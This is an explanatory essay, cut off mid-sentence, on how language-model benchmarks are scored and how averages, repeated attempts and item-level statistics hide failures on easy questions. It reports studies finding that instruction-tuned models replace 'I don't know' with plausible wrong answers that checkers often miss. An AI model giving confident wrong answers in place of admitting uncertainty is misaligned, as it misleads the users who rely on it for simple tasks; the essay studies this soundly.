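# Confident wrong answers from language models on easy questions, and what overall exam scores hide

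## How language models are examined and what a score is taken to mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using estimates of how likely each piece is to follow the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. By late 2026 the best models could answer mathematical questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades, but language models still gave wrong answers to some questions that most people find easy.

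On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers by adding up certain products of its entries. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the proofs show that the work of computing the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) rates that check well above what a journal would normally require.

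*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary tasks, appeared one day later. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from more than one company get it wrong.

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper about consultants who used AI, describes a "jagged technological frontier" where AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that look about as hard. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came up with "jagged intelligence" in a post of July 25, 2024, for models that solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with what he called "very dumb problems". According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, then pointed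 to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy allowed that the phrase might have come from there. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation itself to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that AI systems could surpass people at some tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones.

### Items, keys and repeated attempts

A test for language models, which researchers call a benchmark, is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Each question, together with its marked answer, is an item. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), for instance, has 2,500 items, multiple-choice and short-answer, from dozens of academic subjects. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits any such test into three operations: select the items, score each answer, and combine the scores. In the usual case the tester uses all *n* items, gives 1 for a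 right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean:

overall score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here sⱼ is the mark, 1 or 0, for item *j*.

A model generally writes an explanation around its final answer, but in all three benchmarks used for *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) the marker compares only the final answer with the key, so bad reasoning that ends in the right number earns full credit. The marker is often another language model, which can recognise that "0.5" and "one half" are the same answer. In that paper, a small marking model gave the same mark as a larger one on all but 15 of 2,000 sampled answers (99.25% agreement). Marking errors at that rate hardly matter when models score 60%, but they are nearly as common as the mistakes the test is supposed to find when models score 99%.

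A model can also answer the same question differently on a second try. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens; at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Testers use different temperatures, and often they cannot choose. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art-history questions, used 0 for Anthropic's models and 1 for Google's, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5 models at their fixed default of 1. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, used 1 throughout, partly because several leading models accept no other value.

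Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same output twice. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons: companies that host models process many requests together in batches, and many models route each piece of text through only some of their internal parts. The effect on averages can be small. When one model in that study marked physics work at several temperatures without a reference solution, its mean error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 of the available marks. But an average can stay steady while many individual answers change between right and wrong from run to run, and a person who asks a question once sees only one of those answers.

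Some testers collect several attempts per problem. In one experiment in *GlyphBench* (2026), four models each answered 3,100 problems three times, giving 9,300 attempts per model. *GlyphBench* reports two figures from these answers: the share of all attempts that were correct, and pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of its three attempts is correct. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, while the stricter pass^k is the chance that all *k* are. A problem that a model gets right on two of three attempts adds two thirds of a point to ordinary accuracy, a full point to pass@3 and nothing to pass^3.

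The right measure depends on whether anyone can check the answer. A mathematician using a proof checker such as Lean needs only one correct proof, and the checker rejects the bad ones, so pass@k is close to the right measure. Someone who has a model count objects in a picture usually asks once and can check the answer only by counting the objects themselves. Ordinary accuracy fits that case better, and pass^k fits better still if the same job comes up every day.

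The last step, combining the marks, determines how much each kind of question counts. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, has 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, in a plain average, a model can gain more from being good at law than it loses from being bad at chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general ability. *Humanity's Last Exam* leans towards mathematics, which makes up 41% of the items according to Riemer and Peter (2026) in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

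Test designers also have a reason to leave easy questions out. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and a test on which they all score that high no longer separates them. Researchers call such a test saturated. *Humanity's Last Exam* responded by rejecting any candidate question that a leading model could already answer. This makes sense for ranking the best models, but it also means that scores on the newest exams provide very little information about how models handle simple questions.

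### Why a high score supports trust in a person

Readers are used to inferring a person's broader ability from an exam score. An exam contains only a few dozen of the thousands of questions that could be asked about a subject, and employers and licensing boards rely on the result. Riemer and Peter give the example that a student who scores well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer.

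The inference rests on two assumptions. The first is that skills build on one another. A student who can solve a quadratic equation can multiply, because hardly anyone learns quadratics without multiplication. The second is that errors rise with difficulty, so a candidate's mistakes fall mostly among the hardest questions. If both hold, an examiner who has seen a candidate pass the hard part has little need to check the easy part.

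The statistics used in human testing rely on the second assumption. According to *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing*, testers expect a person of medium ability to pass the easy tasks, fail the difficult ones and get about half right near their own level. In the ideal case, called a Guttman pattern, every item the person passes is easier than every item they fail. One measure of departure from this pattern counts the pairs of items in which the person passes the harder item and fails the easier one. Testers take a high count as a sign of carelessness, guessing or cheating.

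*A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices*, a study of a picture-puzzle test of reasoning, reports that participant 1107 passed items 1 to 3, failed 4 to 6, passed 7 to 11 and failed 12. Items 4 to 6 are much easier than items 7 to 11, so in at least fifteen pairs of items the participant failed the easier one and passed the harder one. Three other statistics also crossed their warning thresholds, and the researchers classified the participant as a guesser. The participant's total was 8 out of 12, the same as that of someone who passed the first eight items and failed the last four.

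When a person fails easy items, the tester concludes that their passes on hard items were partly luck. The tester can't explain a model's computer-checked proof that way, and so has to accept that the same model really did solve a hard problem and fail an easy one.

According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), a few questions are enough to test people's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand things in only a few, structured ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. Let f* be the correct understanding of a concept and F_h the set of all the ways people understand it, right or wrong. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that anyone whose understanding belongs to F_h and who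 answers all of them correctly must hold f*. A good exam consists of keystones. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways outside F_h, a model can pass every keystone without holding f*.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and the same share of the time when asked to edit one. They misjudged whether a given example fit the concept in about 27% of cases, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than a coin toss. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in use today. The experiment does establish that the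 abilities to define a concept and to use it, which go together in people, can occur separately in a model.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, the definition used in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). For comparing groups, Sühr and colleagues add a condition called measurement invariance, which requires that the pattern of answers among test-takers of equal ability not depend on their group. Testers check this when they give one test to speakers of different languages. Unless it also holds between people and models, a score of 90% may not mean the same thing for a model as for a graduate.

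Riemer and Peter go too far in holding that, for AI, an exam measures only performance on the exam itself. Mancoridis and colleagues themselves note that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from some pool should score about 95% on another sample from the same pool, which is useful to anyone whose real work resembles the pool. But the score does not guarantee similar results on a different kind of question, and easier questions count as a different kind unless skills build on one another in language models and errors rise with difficulty. Researchers have now tested both assumptions experimentally.

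### What "easy" and "confident" mean

Researchers running such experiments have to define "easy", which has at least three meanings. A question may be easy for people to answer, which a researcher can measure by giving it to people and counting the correct answers. People may expect it to be easy, which they can judge without answering it. Or models may usually get it right. The mug picture is easy for people and looks easy, yet some models fail it. Most discussions of the subject call a question easy if most people without special training answer it correctly or expect to. The difference between doing so and expecting to matters because users rely on a model where they think the task is simple for it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also refer to expectation when they describe tasks "seemingly similar in difficulty level".

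Morris and colleagues measure models against human performance. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these figures across tasks, which was 1.50 for this model. It was 0.91 for the later Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model had caught up on the puzzles. The researchers say that two tasks only illustrate the method. By this definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, however uneven its abilities were. Because the index uses whole-test scores, a few absurd mistakes in a test the model otherwise did well on would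 barely change it.

"Confident" is also ambiguous. It can describe tone, as when a model states its answer without saying "probably" or admitting that it does not know. It can describe a stated probability, as when a user asks how sure the model is and it writes "95%". Researchers compare such statements with the actual rate of correct answers, and call the agreement between the two calibration. Or it can describe the internal probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer while producing them. Ordinary users never see this number. It also applies to a particular wording rather than to the underlying claim, so if a correct answer can be phrased in ten ways, its probability may be split among them.

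In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. Given a board one move from completion, it made several wrong moves and lost, and it had assigned its first missteps a probability of over 97%. Its entire vocabulary was 17 symbols for tiles, the blank square and the end of the game. It could not have hedged or stated a percentage, so "confidently wrong" can only mean that it assigned a high probability to a wrong move. With a chatbot, confidence can also refer to the wording of an answer or a stated percentage, and these measures can conflict. For example, a chatbot may write "certainly" before an answer that would have changed if it had been sampled again.

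Researchers can observe a model's confidence in its output, where a confident wrong answer is one given without hedging or with a high stated probability of being right. The usual marking scheme gives zero to a confident wrong answer, a hedged wrong answer and an "I don't know" alike.

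## What an average can and cannot show, worked through with numbers

Averaging the marks also discards the information about which questions a model got wrong. Take an invented test with 40 items that people find easy, 40 of medium difficulty and 20 hard ones, and two invented models that give these numbers of correct answers:

| | Easy (40 items) | Medium (40 items) | Hard (20 items) | Overall score |
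|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 36 | 8 | 84% |
| Model B | 34 | 33 | 17 | 84% |

Model A never fails an easy question but fails 60% of the hard ones. Model B fails 15% of the easy questions, 17.5% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones, so its error rate barely depends on difficulty. Anyone who sees only the overall scores will think the two models are equally good.

### The test's mix of questions and the user's

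Suppose an office uses a model mainly for routine work, and 90% of its questions are easy, 8% medium and 2% hard. To find the error rate the office should expect, multiply each category's error rate by its share of the work and add up:

Model A: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.020

Model B: 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.175 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.152

For every 1,000 questions, the office gets about 20 wrong answers from Model A and 152 from Model B. Of Model B's errors, 135 are on easy questions, which the staff are least likely to check. A research group whose questions are 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard would do better with Model B, which would have an error rate of about 16%, compared with 39% for Model A.

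The general rule is that a score is a weighted mean. Let a be a model's accuracy in a category, w the category's share of the test and u its share of the user's questions. Then, adding over all categories:

test score = Σ w·a

accuracy for the user = Σ u·a

difference = Σ (u − w)·a

The difference disappears whenever the user's share of questions in each category matches the test's, or the model is equally accurate in every category. Model B is almost equally accurate across categories, so its 84% test score is close to its accuracy in the office (84.8%) and in the research group (84.2%). Model A also scores 84% on the test, but it is 98% accurate in the office and 61% accurate in the research group. Test makers seldom know a given user's shares, and because users differ, no single test could match every user's.

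An overall score limits how bad a category can be. If the score is S and a category makes up a share w of the test, the category's error rate cannot exceed (1 − S)/w. For a score of 84% and a category with 40% of the items, the error rate in that category is at most 40%. But the limit is useless for small categories. A model that scores 99% on a 1,000-item test has made ten mistakes, and if only ten items involve counting objects in pictures, it may have failed all of them.

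*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures the mismatch between a test and a target workload with a single number. The paper treats a benchmark as a set of weights spread along a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. It uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of weights into the other, where work is the share of weight moved times the distance it moves. With easy questions at 0, medium ones at 0.5 and hard ones at 1, the invented test is 0.34 away from the office's workload. The paper proves that the gap between two models on the test can differ from their gap on the workload by at most this distance times the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. That rate is 1.05 for Models A and B, so the limit is about 36 percentage points. The actual shift is 13.2 points, from a tie to a clear lead for Model A.

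Rankings of real systems reverse in the same way. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,145 requests that each contain a hidden impossibility. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, against 45.5% for GPT-5.5. But on requests where a tool lacked a property it needed, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water, GPT-5.5 led by 52.8% to 30.3%. If such requests made up more than about 39% of the total, and the other three kinds split the rest equally, GPT-5.5 would come first overall. The researchers selected items that made models fail, so these percentages do not estimate everyday error rates.

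*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) reports a similar reversal among search methods that find skills, which are packaged sets of instructions, for an AI agent. One type of query supplied 774 of the 1,235 test cases. BGE reranking led when that type had at least half the weight in the average, but another method, RRF, led when that type had no weight.

### Which items fail

Three broad categories locate errors only crudely. A tester can see the whole pattern by listing the marks from the easiest item to the hardest, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The patterns 111100 and 110110 both contain four right answers, but in 110110 the test-taker fails the third item and passes the fourth and fifth, which are harder. Testers call each pairing of a failed item with a harder passed item a Guttman error, so 110110 has two. Of the 15 ways to get four out of six items right, only 111100 has no Guttman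 errors.

The invented test has 3,200 pairs of items from different difficulty categories. A Guttman error is a pair in which a model fails the easier item and passes the harder one. Model A makes 32 of these errors, because it fails four medium items and passes eight hard ones. Model B makes 419. If Model B's 16 wrong answers had been spread randomly across the items, we would expect about 430 errors, so knowing how hard a question is barely helps predict whether Model B will fail it.

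Item response theory attaches probabilities to such patterns. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has a single ability and each item a single difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which uses models of this family to study AI systems as markers, gives the formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher, and 98% if it is four units higher.

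Under this formula, 111100 is always more probable than 110110. The patterns differ only on items 3 and 5, so the first is more probable by a factor of exp(difficulty of item 5 − difficulty of item 3). If neighbouring items are one unit apart, that is e², or about 7.4. This factor doesn't depend on ability, so both patterns lead to the same estimate of ability, and a tester who wants that estimate needs only the total. This supports reporting a single number, provided that the formula describes the test-taker.

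Person-fit statistics check whether it does. *TopicResponse* (2016), a study of measurement in online courses, describes a common one called outfit. For each item, the tester subtracts the predicted probability P from the mark (1 or 0) and divides the result by its standard deviation, √(P(1 − P)). Outfit is the mean of the squares of these figures. A value near 1 is normal, and a higher value means that the answers are less predictable than the formula expects. A failed item contributes exp(ability − difficulty) before averaging, so its contribution rises steeply as the item gets easier. For six items one unit apart, with difficulties from −2.5 to 2.5, a total of four gives an estimated ability of about 1.12 and these values:

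| Answers, easiest item first | Total | Guttman errors | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111100 | 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 110110 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 011110 | 4 | 4 | 6.7 |

A value of 1.2 is unremarkable on a six-item test. The 6.7 comes almost entirely from the failure on the easiest item, which this test-taker had a 97% chance of passing according to the formula.

*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies a related statistic, Zh, to language models' answers on medical tests and flags values below −1.96. It classes an item as very hard if fewer than 20% of the models answered it correctly. Most models that had low ability on a topic but got three or more very hard items right were flagged. Under plain accuracy, those answers would have counted as evidence of competence.

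Person-fit statistics can find errors that look absurd to people only if question difficulty is measured on people. If the tester estimates difficulty from models' answers instead, a question that nearly every person gets right and most models get wrong will count as hard, so failing it won't make a model's answers look unusual. Statistics based on models' answers can still identify a model whose answers are unusual compared with those of other models.

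Any such check also needs the response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A published one for *Humanity's Last Exam* covers 19 models and 1,792 items, with marks in 39% of its cells. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces the data for such a table, but testers routinely discard it after calculating the totals.

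### Errors that move and errors that stay

A single mark in each cell cannot show whether the model would fail the same item again. For that a tester needs repeated attempts. If a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly, and its k attempts are independent, then for that item:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester then averages over the items. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out the usual way to estimate pass@k for programs that automatic tests can check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents.

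Suppose a model makes errors at random and has a 98% chance of answering any item correctly on each attempt. The chance that four attempts at an item all succeed (pass^4) is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is almost 100%. A second model always answers 98 items out of 100 correctly and always fails the other two. It also scores 98% on a single attempt, and its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 98%.

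Both models make about two mistakes per run of the test. One makes them on different items each time, so over four runs it gets nearly eight items in a hundred wrong at least once, while the other misses the same two items every time. For any average accuracy m, pass^k lies between m^k, when every item carries the same risk of error, and m, when the model gets each item either always right or always wrong. The average alone doesn't determine where in that range a model falls.

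Whether errors are random or fixed affects what a user can do about them. Taking the majority answer of three attempts cuts a 2% error rate to about 0.12% if the errors are random, but leaves it at 2% if they are fixed. Getting the same answer a second time gives the user some extra reason to believe it if errors are random, but none if they are fixed. So the model with the higher pass^4 is not better in every way. With fixed errors, though, a developer can find the two bad items and warn people about them.

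Real models with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both pass 29% of single attempts, but Kimi K3's rate of passing all eight attempts is 0%, while GLM-5.2's is 16%. Rankings can also change with the measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts but second on success in all twenty.

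*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, adds a measure called agreement, the share of cases in which all attempts return the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k from agreement leaves the share of cases in which the model returns the same wrong verdict every time. These cases will mislead anyone who takes consistency as a sign of truth.

Pass^k is the chance that a model gets an item right on all k attempts. If a model gets an item right on 6 of 8 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^4 is the share of possible sets of four attempts that are all correct, which is 15 of 70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴, or 32%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this method gives estimates that are too high on average. Even a good estimate describes only repetition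 under identical conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts this consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness when conditions change, the ability to tell when a failure is likely, and the severity of failures.

### How little a small group can prove

An average over all items can mislead, so testers could report a score for each kind of question. Each of these scores would be less certain than the average because it is based on fewer items.

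Suppose a model answers five out of five easy questions correctly. If its true accuracy is p, the chance of this is p⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.55. So a perfect result on five questions is compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% standard, with a model that fails 45% of the time. By the same calculation, Model A's 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7.2%. At that rate, the office would see errors in about 8.5% of its work, compared with the simple estimate of 2.0%. After 300 items with no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%. In general, after *n* items with no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so a tester who wants to establish that a model fails fewer than one easy question in a thousand needs about 3,000 of them, with no failures.

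Asking the same few questions many times does not solve the problem. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds 48% of the time. A tester who treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gets a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points. The variance of the average is

(τ² + v/N) / M

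where M is the number of tasks, N the number of attempts at each, τ² the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and v the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Extra attempts shrink only v/N. To learn how a model handles easy questions in general, a tester has to write more easy questions. Even then, a larger supply cannot repair a selection that does not resemble the questions people ask.

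A tester who checks many categories can also mistake chance errors for a weak spot. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% in each of 50 categories, and it answers 20 items in each. Any one category has a 1.6% chance of showing four or more errors, which is a score of 80% or lower. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 50 is 55%.

If Models A and B had the same true error rate on easy questions, all six errors would fall on one of them about 2.6% of the time. Such a split is fairly good evidence of a difference if the tester had decided beforehand to compare the easy items, but weak evidence if the tester searched 50 groups of items and picked the most striking one.

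A tester can guard against false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before calling any category weak. With 50 categories, the common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 50, so a category of 20 items needs six errors to count as weak. But a category with a true error rate of 15%, three times the model's normal rate, would reach six errors only about 7% of the time. A better approach is to treat a category that seems weak as a hypothesis and test the model only on new items of the same kind.

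### The case for a single score

An overall score is much less noisy than a score on a small subject. If the items are a random sample and a model answers 84% correctly, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points on 100 items and 0.4 on 10,000. For a subject with 20 items and the same accuracy, it is 8.2 points. If models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, a model's results in other subjects also help to predict its accuracy in the 20-item subject, perhaps better than those 20 results do.

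Abilities do rise and fall together, at least across models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds as between those of the same kind.

Psychologists found the same regularity in human test scores in 1904 and called the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers can measure its share by finding the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between test-takers. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), this sum typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people, but it explained 90% among 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.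 Larger collections give lower but still high figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, alongside up to two smaller factors.

Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on this regularity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the method puts models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, much as item response theory does with people and items. The index is useful for tracking progress as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, but it cannot show errors on individual items because it uses each benchmark's average score. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even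 if it is very capable in its own field.

Part of the correlation comes from including models of very different ages. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. On a set of four benchmarks, it was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 on, though these groups contained only eight and four models. People usually choose between models of about the same age, so the general factor is probably less informative for that choice than you would expect from the headline figures.

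Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *AI Cartography* with over 4,000 openly available models. A strong general factor plus an extra ability for each benchmark best described their data. When they re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, the order mostly held, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. They also prove that, if their description is right, two models can have identical scores on every benchmark and still have different underlying abilities. So, unlike under the Rasch formula, the total score doesn't contain all the information a tester needs.

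Researchers disagree about what the general factor is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely reflects model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch also found a second, smaller component that distinguished Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is correct, a skill that developers neither train nor measure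 could lag far behind the rest, even if people find it easy.

But even a perfect correlation would not answer the office's question. Suppose five models score 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% overall, and each scores exactly 15 points lower on easy questions about everyday objects. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, so a buyer could rank the models on everyday objects without testing them on any. But a buyer who relied on the overall score would expect the best model to fail 5% of those questions, and it would fail 20%. Correlations between tests show which model is likely to do better, but finding out how often a model fails on easy questions requires measuring its accuracy at each level of difficulty, using questions whose difficulty for people is known.

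## Studies that follow accuracy from easy questions to hard ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made these measurements for 32 models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The models came out between 2020 and 2023. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. The others, which Zhou and colleagues call "shaped-up" models, were trained further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers.

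### Five tasks and a human scale of difficulty

The questions came from five task sets. For each set, the researchers looked for a property that matched how hard people expect a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum. They then converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people who would fail the question according to survey participants' estimates.

| Task set | Items | Measure of difficulty | Easiest published sample item, with its rating |
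|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | Unscramble "efe" (18) |
| Place knowledge | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city less than 27 km from Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | People's judgements | What shining a light through a diamond can do (37) |
| Text transformations | 730 | Word counts and amount of editing | Extract the domain from an email address (39) |

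The models received each item in 15 phrasings. For addition, one phrasing began "Make the addition of" and another began "The sum of". With the temperature at 0, the models produced about 4.2 million answers, which automatic rules sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that did not answer the question.

### Accuracy fell with difficulty, but errors began at the easiest level

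For all the models, accuracy fell on average as difficulty rose, as examiners assume it does for people. The correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. But the models also failed items at the lowest difficulty levels, and no LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

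A model's errors can correlate strongly with difficulty even when it makes many errors on easy questions. For example, if a model's accuracy falls steadily from 80% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest, difficulty predicts its errors very well, but it still fails one in five of the easiest. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model answers everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. This is the Guttman pattern applied to a whole set of questions. Shaped-up models had lower concordance than raw ones.

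Concordance can fall even when a model gets no worse at anything. If the model keeps its accuracy on easy items and improves on hard ones, its curve flattens and its concordance drops, so the word "less" in the paper's title partly reflects the choice of measure. GPT-4 is more accurate than the 2020 models on both short and long sums, but its failures are harder to anticipate. Users who knew that the 2020 models could not add would never have asked them to, but someone who has seen GPT-4 add 50-digit numbers may trust it with a short sum.

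### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

The rise in wrong answers is harder to put down to the choice of measure. The raw models often avoided the question. The shaped-up models nearly always gave an answer, and a larger share of all their answers were wrong. To track this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question:

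incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 45 and gets 15 wrong. Of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 15 wrong, a ratio of 25%. A newer model answers 65 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong, so its ratio is 30/35, or 86%. The newer model is much more accurate but gives twice as many wrong answers. The ratio should be reported alongside the raw counts, because a model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no avoidance would have a ratio of 100%.

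In the real data, avoidance almost disappeared with GPT-4. It also rarely increased with difficulty, even though the models were more likely to fail on harder questions. Among raw models, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with training compute, even though the share of right answers also rose.

Much of the older models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than an admission of their limits. When shaped-up models avoided a question, the output was more often an explicit "I don't know." But users can see at once that a rambling non-answer is useless, while a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot. The people who checked the models' answers in a second survey often missed the errors.

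Rephrasing the question did not solve the problem. Shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording than raw ones, but some wordings that worked better than average on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones. A user who chose a wording by testing it on hard questions could therefore get more wrong answers on easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. Developers had added more difficult material to the training data, which may have outweighed simple examples, and training with human feedback had usually penalised hedged answers.

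### How many of the questions were easy

The researchers split each task set into 30 difficulty levels of equal size, so the "easiest level" is easy only relative to the rest of that set. In place knowledge, the three published samples have difficulty ratings of 91.7, 92.6 and 99.9, which means people expect nearly everyone to fail them. Errors on the easiest level of that set would therefore probably not surprise a user. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty ratings run high in some sets because most of the people they surveyed were not experts.

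The evidence about simple questions therefore comes mainly from the other four sets. On the science set, the best model, GPT-4, was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. That is close to the safe region the researchers were looking for, and they report it as the only exception. The anagrams and text transformations are better evidence of absurd failures, since some of those items are plainly easy and GPT models still got them wrong.

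The models are also old. The study left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and systems that pass work to other software, such as a calculator, which would make errors in addition unlikely.

In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" for "myyum", which unscrambles to "yummy". Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a very hard geography question but failed a much simpler one whose answer was Munich. On some of the hardest 1% of tasks, the o1 models spent 50 to 140 seconds or more before giving wrong answers instead of declining to answer.

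These examples are anecdotal. The researchers picked pairs that illustrate the problem and did not report how many they tried, so the pairs show that reasoning models could still fail in this way, but not how often.

### Pairs of problems, one built from the other

Ranking questions by letters or carries leaves some doubt about whether one is really easier than another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed most of that doubt in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve* by building each hard problem from an easy one. In one easy problem, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the question is how many bedrooms there are. In the hard version, each bedroom also has two windows, and the question is how many windows there are. Anyone who solves it properly has to work out the number of bedrooms on the way.

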